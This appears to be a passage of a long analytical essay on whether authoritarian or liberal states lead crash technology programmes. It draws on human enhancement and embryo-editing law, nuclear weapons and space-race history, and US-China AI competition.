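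Many Singaporeans were furious, including graduate women who stood to benefit. Two senior figures in the ruling party also opposed the scheme. In the December 1984 election the party's share of the vote fell from 78% to 65%, although a proposal to delay access to pension savings had also angered voters. In March 1985 a minister said he would recommend abolishing the school priority, and The Straits Times (1985) reported that he doubted it would persuade graduates to have more children. The government ended the priority within about a year of introducing it. The party had kept all but two seats in parliament, but the lost votes seem to have been enough to make it change the policy.

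### China: edited babies and a misreported study

He Jiankui's gene-edited babies are the best-known Chinese case, but his attempt to protect them from HIV was not part of a government enhancement plan. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded in 2019 that he had evaded supervision in pursuit of fame. The American news site STAT later published documents suggesting that public grants had paid for some of the work, so parts of the state may have supported it without knowing what it was for.

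China had rules against using edited embryos for pregnancy but no specific crime to charge He Jiankui with. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Parliament then amended the criminal code, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison. Ethics guidelines from the science ministry in July 2024 ruled out clinical research on heritable editing but allowed laboratory work on embryos. On paper, Chinese law is now stricter than American law, because it makes implanting an edited embryo a crime.

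In 2013 BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen, was collecting DNA from about 2,000 people with very high intelligence, many of them Americans, to look for genetic variants they shared. The study involved no embryos, and its sample was far too small to produce a useful genetic score for intelligence. Later genetic studies of education needed more than a million people. The idea that China breeds geniuses comes largely from an interview about BGI that Vice magazine published that year under the headline "China Is Engineering Genius Babies".

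One of the scientists involved in the BGI study, the American physicist Stephen Hsu, later co-founded Genomic Prediction, an American company that tests embryos for IVF patients in the United States. In 2025 he told a conference in Berkeley that future historians would single out their meeting as the moment when "humans seized control of their own evolution", according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

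### The claims about enhanced soldiers

In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had tested biological enhancement on its soldiers. He cited American intelligence but published none of it, and he didn't say whether the tests involved genes, drugs or something else. His description is broad enough to include testing a stimulant on pilots, which the American armed forces have done.

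Public evidence shows interest but no programme. Chinese military writers have discussed gene editing and brain implants as future sources of advantage. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that a team at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences had put a gene from the water bear, a tiny, hardy animal, into human embryonic stem cells. The altered cells survived radiation better. The experiment used cells in a dish, and a soldier made from such cells would have to start as an embryo.

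In December 2021, the US government restricted exports to the academy and 11 of its institutes, accusing them of supporting the Chinese military with biotechnology, including "purported brain-control weaponry". An export restriction requires much less proof than a criminal trial, so this one adds little to the evidence for enhanced soldiers.

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body created by Congress, described genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers as a possible future threat. It mainly proposed spending at least $15 billion over five years on American biotechnology as a whole, including manufacturing and medical supplies. That is about 0.01% of GDP a year, a fortieth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. A defence act passed that December adopted some of the commission's ideas, such as a biotechnology office in the Pentagon, and limited federal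 business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. Neither measure set up a programme to enhance people.

### The United States: military research

American military research concentrates on adults and on changes that wear off. Air force pilots have long used stimulants on lengthy missions. DARPA has funded several attempts to go further. One programme, started in 2016, tested whether mild electrical stimulation of the nerves could help people learn skills such as languages at least 30% faster. Another funded six teams to build brain-computer interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery.

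These projects have had modest results so far, and none has given ordinary soldiers a large and lasting gain in ability. The Special Operations Command also spent about six years on a powered armour suit. It gave up on the complete suit in 2019 but kept some of the parts.

These efforts were research projects or procurement programmes, each with its own managers and aims, and their budgets were tiny compared with the Manhattan Project's.

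### American law on embryos

The United States effectively bans starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, although no American statute makes it a crime to edit one. Since December 2015, Congress has put a clause in its yearly spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial in which scientists would create or modify an embryo with a heritable genetic change. The FDA must treat an application for such a trial as if it had never arrived, and starting a pregnancy with such an embryo without the agency's permission would be illegal.

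Because the clause belongs to a spending law, Congress has to keep renewing it. If Congress left it out once, the FDA could begin to review applications, though it could still refuse them. A separate clause from 1996 bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. Private laboratories can do such research in many states, which is one reason companies, rather than the government, lead this field in the United States.

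US federal law places almost no restrictions on embryo selection. A clinic can offer parents a score for an embryo's disease risk, height or intelligence without any agency's approval. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised doctors in 2024 not to offer polygenic scores for embryos yet, but its advice isn't binding.

### Start-ups that want to edit embryos

At least three American companies set out in 2025 to explore embryo editing. One, Manhattan Genomics, took its name from the Manhattan Project because its co-founder Cathy Tie compared the technology's importance to that of the atomic bomb, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). The company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. Tie has since started Origin Genomics, which tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos.

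Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. That is roughly 1/4,000 of the annual cost of a programme at the Manhattan Project's peak share. The third company is Bootstrap Bio. People in the field think editing an embryo might eventually cost only a few thousand dollars, because a laboratory would inject a single cell instead of treating a whole body.

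Tie says she wants only to prevent inherited disease, and hopes her company's data will persuade Congress to drop the budget clause. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts such assurances. He told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that the companies are "really in the business of embryo" improvement. His suspicion is hard to test while nobody is selling a product, but investors and researchers at the Berkeley conference openly discussed making children smarter and stronger.

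A company could also go abroad. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who has advised government agencies, told NPR that "genome-editing tourism" was her main fear for what comes next. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

### Europe, Israel and Singapore

British law bars clinics from implanting embryos whose nuclear DNA has been altered. It makes an exception for mitochondrial donation, in which a donor egg supplies healthy versions of a few genes outside the cell nucleus, to prevent serious disease. Clinics may test embryos only for conditions that the regulator has approved, which rules out choosing embryos by a score for intelligence. Patients have got round this by asking for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company for scoring, as the Guardian reported in December 2025.

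Most European states restrict editing more firmly. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention forbids any intervention meant to change the DNA of descendants, and about 30 countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed, but Germany has had its own criminal ban since 1990. European Union law also prohibits clinical trials of gene therapies that would alter a person's heritable DNA.

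European armed forces have also considered enhancement. In 2020 an ethics committee of the French defence ministry approved research on enhanced soldiers, within limits. The minister, Florence Parly, said the policy was yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's mutation. The following year, the British and German defence ministries published a joint study that explored options for human augmentation but did not launch a programme.

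Israel funds IVF more generously than almost any other country, so it would already have the clinics for an embryo-selection programme. A 1999 law temporarily banned heritable editing but allowed the health minister to permit exceptions, and parliament later extended the ban. Singapore's official bioethics committee advised in 2024 against using heritable editing in patients for now.

### Surveys of law and opinion

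In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues looked for policies relevant to embryo editing in 106 countries and found them in 96. Seventy-five of the 96 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those (Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates) allowed some exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. The other 21 either had no clear rule on pregnancy or left it undecided, and a company looking for somewhere to operate would probably start with them.

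The public in most countries accepts gene editing for health far more readily than for ability. In 2019 and 2020, the Pew Research Center asked people in 20 countries and territories, not including China, about changing a baby's genes. In the median country, 70% approved of treating a serious disease the baby would be born with, but only 14% approved of making the baby more intelligent. India was an exception, with 64% in favour of editing for intelligence.

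Americans are more open to embryo selection than to gene editing. In 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked 6,823 people whether they would use each to raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Thirty-eight per cent said they would probably use embryo selection if they were already having IVF and the test was free and safe, against 28% for gene editing. In a 2024 survey of 1,435 Americans, 77% approved of screening embryos for physical illness but only 36% approved of screening for behavioural traits, including intelligence.

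A voluntary programme might therefore find enough parents to start small. But a large programme would need people to undergo IVF just to get the test, and those who say they would accept a free test during IVF have not agreed to that.

### Is any government running such a programme now?

There is no public evidence that any government runs a human enhancement programme that meets the definition. This absence is most telling for large genetic programmes, which would be hard to hide. IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, according to Undark, so a programme of 10,000 selected births a year would use about a tenth of the country's present capacity, and doctors, suppliers and parents would notice. A country with hundreds of clinics could hide a few dozen births, but that would be an experiment, far smaller than a Manhattan-style programme.

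The laws against editing are a poor guide to what a government might do in secret. East German law banned the misuse of medicines while the state was drugging its athletes, and the Stasi had to hide the programme from ordinary citizens as well as foreigners. One patient's wife, a pharmacist, reported his steroid treatment to a district official, who classed it as a crime. The authorities then confiscated the patient's medical records and kept him in a closed hospital for almost a year.

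For drugs and other temporary enhancements, the lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to think that no secret programme exists. Journalists had suspected East German doping since the 1970s, and an athlete who fled to the West brought her tablets with her, but the full scale of the programme became known only when the archives opened. A trial on a few hundred soldiers would be much easier to conceal than the treatment of thousands of athletes who competed on television.

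## Would an authoritarian or a liberal state be first?

People disagree about whether authoritarian or liberal states are more likely to win technological races, and both sides rely on premises that are only partly true. Many expect authoritarian states to win because their rulers can give orders that an elected government can't. Others expect liberal states to win because they have more money, more talent and more freedom to point out mistakes.

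### The two arguments

The case for an authoritarian state runs as follows:

1. Its rulers can command money, factories and people. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, cite an estimate that North Korea spends nearly 2% of its GDP on nuclear weapons, about five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. But 2% of a small economy doesn't buy much, and elected governments also spend heavily when they feel threatened.
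2. Rulers who face no elections can plan for decades. But nobody can hold them to the plan, and a successor may drop it.
3. They can override objections from taxpayers, neighbours and even the people they experiment on. But some objections are warnings that the work is going wrong.
4. They can keep secrets. But a secret project can also hide its failures from the ruler.
5. So an authoritarian state will get there first.

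The conclusion needs a further premise, that the ruler picks an achievable goal and finds out quickly when the work is failing.

The case for a liberal state has the same shape:

1. Talented people want to live there. But a government can refuse them visas, and they can go home.
2. Private investors pay for many rival attempts without waiting for a minister's approval. But they pay for what customers will buy, which may not be what the state needs.
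3. Scientists, journalists, courts and competitors can expose mistakes. But companies and secret projects in liberal states hide mistakes too.
4. Its allies are rich. But allies expect a say in return for their help.
5. So a liberal state will get there first.

This argument also leaves something out. Somebody has to direct these scattered strengths towards one goal, whether a government or a company.

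### Ten states and the bomb

Ten states have built nuclear weapons.

| State | First bomb | Government at the time | Main help from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Liberal | British research and refugee scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Authoritarian | Espionage, German uranium and specialists |
| Britain | 1952 | Liberal | Experience from the Manhattan Project |
| France | 1960 | Liberal | Scientists with wartime experience in Canada |
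| China | 1964 | Authoritarian | Soviet plants and advisers |
| Israel | About 1967, undeclared | Liberal | A French reactor |
| India | 1974 | Liberal | A Canadian reactor |
| South Africa | About 1980 | Elected by the white minority | Disputed |
| Pakistan | 1980s, first tested in 1998 | Military for much of the work | Stolen Dutch designs and Chinese help |
| North Korea | 2006 | Authoritarian | A Soviet reactor and Pakistani centrifuge technology |

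Liberal states came first, third and fourth, and make up half the list. That is a slight advantage at most, and the individual cases are more informative than the order.

### Why Germany didn't build one

Germany had an excellent start. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, and the country still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. But the Nazis had driven out Jewish scientists from 1933, and several of them helped the Allies. Two refugees at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in 1940 that an atomic bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Their memorandum led to the British MAUD report.

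David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that about 1,000 people worked on the German nuclear project. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists weren't serious. Heisenberg was still unclear about how much material a bomb required when he heard about Hiroshima. Some historians think he hid what he knew, but Holloway finds it plausible that he never tried very hard to work it out. Holloway adds that German physicists were divided.

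Persecution clearly drove talented scientists out of Germany. But even with all its physicists, Germany would have had to build enormous plants under Allied bombing, with an economy about a third the size of America's. Its failure is good evidence that expelling scientists is foolish, but weaker evidence that dictatorships can't build atomic bombs.

### How the Soviet Union came second

The Soviet bomb project is the best historical example for the authoritarian side. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. Although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the European part of the country, he told the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, to work "on a Russian scale". By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. Prisoners mined ore and put up the building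 for the first plutonium reactor. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, repeats its finding that very few of the imprisoned miners went free even after serving their sentences.

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after its crash programme began. The Americans had taken about as long, although Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

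Spies helped the Soviet Union a great deal. Klaus Fuchs described the American plutonium bomb in detail, and the Soviet scientists, under pressure to be quick, copied it. They still had to check his information, make the plutonium and design the explosives. Georgy Flyorov, one of the physicists, said the intelligence saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives an estimate of six months to two years. On these estimates, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by about 1951 without Fuchs. Its scientists then designed a hydrogen bomb without useful intelligence, and tested a version in 1953.

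The premise that authoritarian states keep secrets better than liberal ones holds up fairly well. Fuchs could drive out of Los Alamos with a scale drawing of the bomb in his car, as the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* recounts. The Soviet Union was an extremely difficult target for American spies, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, and American analysts misjudged its progress.

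But the same suspicion delayed the Soviet project. The government did nothing with the MAUD report when it reached Moscow in October 1941. The German army's approach to the city would have been reason enough, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also feared that the report was a trap. Stalin didn't order research on a uranium bomb until September 1942. Even in mid-1945, shortly before the first American test, Soviet leaders knew a lot about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues about the stolen material, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let them redo the work.

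Beria never trusted the scientists. When a physicist showed him a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could know what it was. The physicist told him to feel its warmth, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. But he protected the physicists while they were useful, so the Soviet project combined very harsh control over labourers with some professional freedom for scientists.

### China's bomb under Mao

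In 1955, when it was very poor, China decided to build a nuclear bomb. Soviet engineers helped construct its enrichment plant, its plutonium reactor and a weapons laboratory modelled on their own, and in June 1958 a Soviet delegation explained how a nuclear weapon worked. The Soviet Union then became reluctant to help and never sent the sample bomb it had promised. Its last nuclear advisers had left by August 1960.

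Mao did as much damage himself. His Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly, caused a famine that killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people and held back the bomb programme, according to the Nuclear Museum. China still tested a bomb on 16 October 1964.

According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *China Builds the Bomb*, the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai credit the Chinese with most of the work on the bomb. The Wilson Center's *Between Aid and Restriction* gives more weight to Soviet help, which had set up a whole nuclear industry before it stopped. These accounts differ mainly in emphasis. China needed foreign help to start but could finish without it, which is also a fair description of a fast follower.

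### Why Iraq and Libya failed

In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counts seven countries that began serious nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's outcome was still open at publication. Later projects should have been easier, since nuclear knowledge had spread. Hymans blames rulers who bully their scientists. Professional staff work well when managers respect their judgement, but if a ruler relies on fear and bribes, staff stop caring about the result, hide bad news and blame one another.

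Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first centrifuge would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel also dropped electromagnetic separation in favour of centrifuges, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), and his black-market purchases attracted foreign attention. Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years and produced no weapons-grade uranium.

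Staff who are afraid to report failures can delay a programme by years. Suppose a programme has to try and abandon three bad designs before it finds a good one. If engineers report each failure after six months, the bad designs take 18 months. If they hide each failure for another year, the bad designs take four and a half years, and extra money does little to reduce that delay.

Muammar Gaddafi bought everything the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had for sale for Libya's nuclear programme, but inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) describes how some Libyan staff stayed away from work because of the commute or because they had taken second jobs.

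She disagrees with Hymans about how much the rulers interfered, and says neither dictator watched his programme closely. Saddam suspected that his scientists weren't telling him everything, but he had nobody competent to check. She also thinks Iraq was dangerously close to a breakthrough in 1991, which Hymans calls a myth. I would expect both neglect and interference in a state with weak institutions, since a ruler who can't audit a project is likely either to ignore it or to send a relative to berate the staff.

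Hiring foreign experts doesn't solve the problem, because a ruler without good scientists can't tell an expert from a fraud. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of nuclear research. In 1951 he announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Perón learned that the claim was false only after it was ridiculed abroad.

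Hymans accepts that export controls and inspections also slowed the later projects, but he says the slowdown began at least 20 years before governments seriously enforced those rules. His argument is more about management than regime type. Stalin's Soviet Union had a large, competent bureaucracy, and he thinks China's programme did well when the Communist Party kept Mao away from it.

### Which dictators want the bomb?

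Earlier studies found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. The political scientists Way and Weeks suspected that "dictatorship" was too broad a category, so they separated personalist rulers, who control the army, the party and appointments themselves, from juntas and ruling parties that can restrain a leader.

Personalist regimes were seeking nuclear weapons in 5.4% to 7% of their years in power, depending on whose programme dates Way and Weeks used. For all other regimes the figure was 2.1% to 2.7%. Badly run programmes last longer, which inflates the personalist figure, so Way and Weeks also analysed programme starts separately. In their basic model, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as others to start a programme in a given year. That result rests on only 15 to 17 starts, and some versions of it miss the usual standard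 of statistical significance.

Together with the record in Iraq and Libya, this suggests that the rulers most eager for a crash programme are often the worst at running one. An authoritarian state with a professional civil service is a much more serious competitor. China has such a civil service today, though Xi Jinping has gathered more power than his recent predecessors, and more personal rule would make it harder for officials to report honestly.

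### One first each in space

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Sputnik was partly a by-product of the arms race, because Soviet warheads were so heavy that the missile built to carry them could also lift a satellite. The Soviet Union was also first partly because of an American choice. The US Army had a rocket that could probably have launched a small satellite in 1956, but the government had given the job to a navy project that wasn't ready.

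In the race to the Moon, the liberal state ran a more centralised programme than the authoritarian one, the opposite of what people expect. NASA had one plan, one budget and a deadline. Soviet leaders didn't commit to a landing until 1964, and rival design bureaus fought over money and engines. To save time and money, the Soviets never test-fired the complete first stage of their N1 rocket on the ground. All four of its flights, between 1969 and 1972, failed.

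Ten successful nuclear weapons programmes, the first satellite and the first Moon landing are too few cases to show whether a liberal or an authoritarian state is more likely to be first. The United States was the world's richest large country in both 1945 and 1969, so wealth alone would have predicted that it would be first to build the bomb and reach the Moon. Wealth wasn't enough on its own, since oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed to build a bomb while famine-stricken China succeeded, but among the leading powers its effect is hard to separate from that of liberal government. Alliances also make the comparison harder, because West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons and nobody knows how quickly they would have built their own. Few liberal states tried to build a bomb and failed, partly because few needed to try.

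### Can an authoritarian state's demands improve its AI?

Modern AI offers some better evidence. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese companies that sell facial recognition to the police. A police contract can give a company access to huge amounts of surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), they compared contracts from police forces with many cameras to contracts from forces with few. Companies that won contracts from the forces with many cameras later released substantially more software for commercial customers.

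*AI-tocracy* (2023), co-written by Andrew Kao, found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after episodes of unrest, and that the technology seemed to reduce later protests. The companies that won the contracts produced more new software and were more likely to export. So an authoritarian government's wish for control can help an AI industry, at least when the state is a natural customer and owns useful data.

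It is unclear how far this applies to AGI. Language models learn mainly from text, so police video helps them little. A chatbot that can discuss anything is also harder for a censor to accept than a camera that recognises faces. State demand may even steer research towards social control. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that state-backed researchers in Wuhan are building a simulated society of millions of virtual people to give officials early warning of social problems. The researchers hope it will also lead to AGI, but nobody has shown that it will.

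### The United States and China now

Private capital is currently the strongest argument that a liberal state would be first. American AI companies raised about 23 times as much private money as Chinese ones in 2025. The American companies also get their chips from factories in allied or friendly countries.

China's government can't end the chip shortage simply by giving orders. Chinese specialists describe Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Shanghai conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026). Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips that they reach through partners abroad, and the government can't requisition data centres in other countries as it can at home.

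State control also has a drawback for companies that need foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership puts off foreign buyers.

The authoritarian side is better at building infrastructure. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how China's government sends computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap power, while American data centres must deal with a patchwork of local permits and electricity authorities. But much of China's drive comes from competition, usually considered a liberal strength. Cities compete for AI companies by offering vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute, and Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million in a single voucher.

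Scientists move from liberal states to authoritarian ones as well as the other way. The two leading scientists at one of Wuhan's AI institutes, Wu Zhiqiang and Song-Chun Zhu, had long careers at American universities and received many US government grants, some from defence agencies. The United States gained from scientists who fled Europe in the 1930s, and could lose that advantage through its own visa policy.

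It is harder to say which country is more open. American researchers and journalists can criticise AI companies freely, but the leading companies keep their best models closed. Chinese developers publish many of theirs, so outsiders can examine them. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, which would weaken that advantage.

A liberal state looks more likely to have AGI first, because American companies have more chips and money and are already slightly ahead. Since the lead belongs to the companies, it is weak evidence of how well a liberal government would run a crash programme. A collapse in AI investment or a successful Chinese chipmaking machine could change the forecast.

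### Human enhancement

Enhancement depends less on money than on consent and law, but even a state that can ignore both would find it hard to impose embryo selection on a large scale. East Germany could give steroids to children because it controlled their schools, coaches and doctors. Embryo selection, by contrast, requires women to take hormones for days, have their eggs removed and then carry a pregnancy. A government could force some women to do this, but forcing hundreds of thousands would require constant policing of family life.

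Romania's dictatorship tried something less demanding in 1966, when it banned most abortions to raise the birth rate. Births nearly doubled the next year, then gradually fell as people found ways round the law. China limited births for decades and now pays parents to have more children, yet births have kept falling. China's change of policy also weakens the idea that authoritarian governments keep to long plans.

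Authoritarian rule can also damage the science. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko persuaded the party to reject modern genetics and ruined the field, while physics survived a similar attack. Peierls credits the courage of leading physicists and the absence of an ambitious charlatan among them. After the war, the state had a further reason to protect physics because it needed physicists for the bomb. Testing a bomb also shows immediately whether the theory behind it works. A ruler who backed a false theory of intelligence might not find out for twenty years, when the children born under the programme had grown up.

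A liberal state with a permissive market does not need to compel anyone to select embryos. American companies already sell embryo scores for intelligence, so private customers may well have had the first children selected this way. This gives liberal states an early start, but only at small scale and for small gains.

It is less clear which kind of state would be first to use embryo editing, since China and the United States both bar clinics from starting pregnancies with edited embryos. An American company working in the Gulf would combine private money from a liberal state with permission from an authoritarian one. An authoritarian government that wanted large-scale enhancement could link DNA to medical and school records more easily than a liberal one could. One Chinese firm told Graylin that it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, which no company in the United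 States or the European Union could match.

### Would being first last?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design three years later. In both cases the Soviet Union caught up before the United States had turned its advantage into lasting control.

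Chinese AI developers have taken about seven months on average to match an American record. If AI improves itself, that interval could matter much more. Suppose ability grows exponentially and doubles every year. A leader seven months ahead is then always about 1.5 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose that each improvement speeds up the next so strongly that ability follows

*A* = *k* / (*T* − *t*)

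where *t* is the present date, *k* is a constant, and *T* is the date at which the formula would give infinite ability. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula can hold only for a while. With 12 months left before *T*, a leader seven months ahead is 19/12, or about 1.6, times as capable. With one month left, it is eight times as capable. The lead in time hasn't changed, but its value has.

Whether AI progress would follow such a curve is disputed. For that to happen, AI systems would have to do nearly all the research and keep finding improvements faster than the remaining problems get harder. Limits on chips, electricity and training time would still apply.

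Copying would reduce the number of months by which the leader was ahead, but perhaps not enough to remove its advantage. At the tenfold research speed in Aschenbrenner's example, a follower that copied each advance after three months would still be 30 months of ordinary progress behind. The leader would have to use that advantage within three months, before the follower obtained the same system.

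The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. He therefore doubts that invention decides these contests. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more people to use new machinery across many industries and pulled ahead. Ding has also found China much weaker at adopting new technologies than at inventing them. Beijing is trying to fix this weakness with its AI Plus plan, which sets targets for adoption.

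Ding's history, like the comparison with electricity, would be a poorer guide to an AI that could install itself and do the work, because the shortage of trained engineers would matter less.

A lead in human enhancement would take longer to build than a lead in AI and would be harder to copy. Spies could steal the method quickly, but a state that started ten years late would still have to wait for its enhanced children to grow up. The leading state would also have to keep its enhanced citizens, who could emigrate unless it closed the border.
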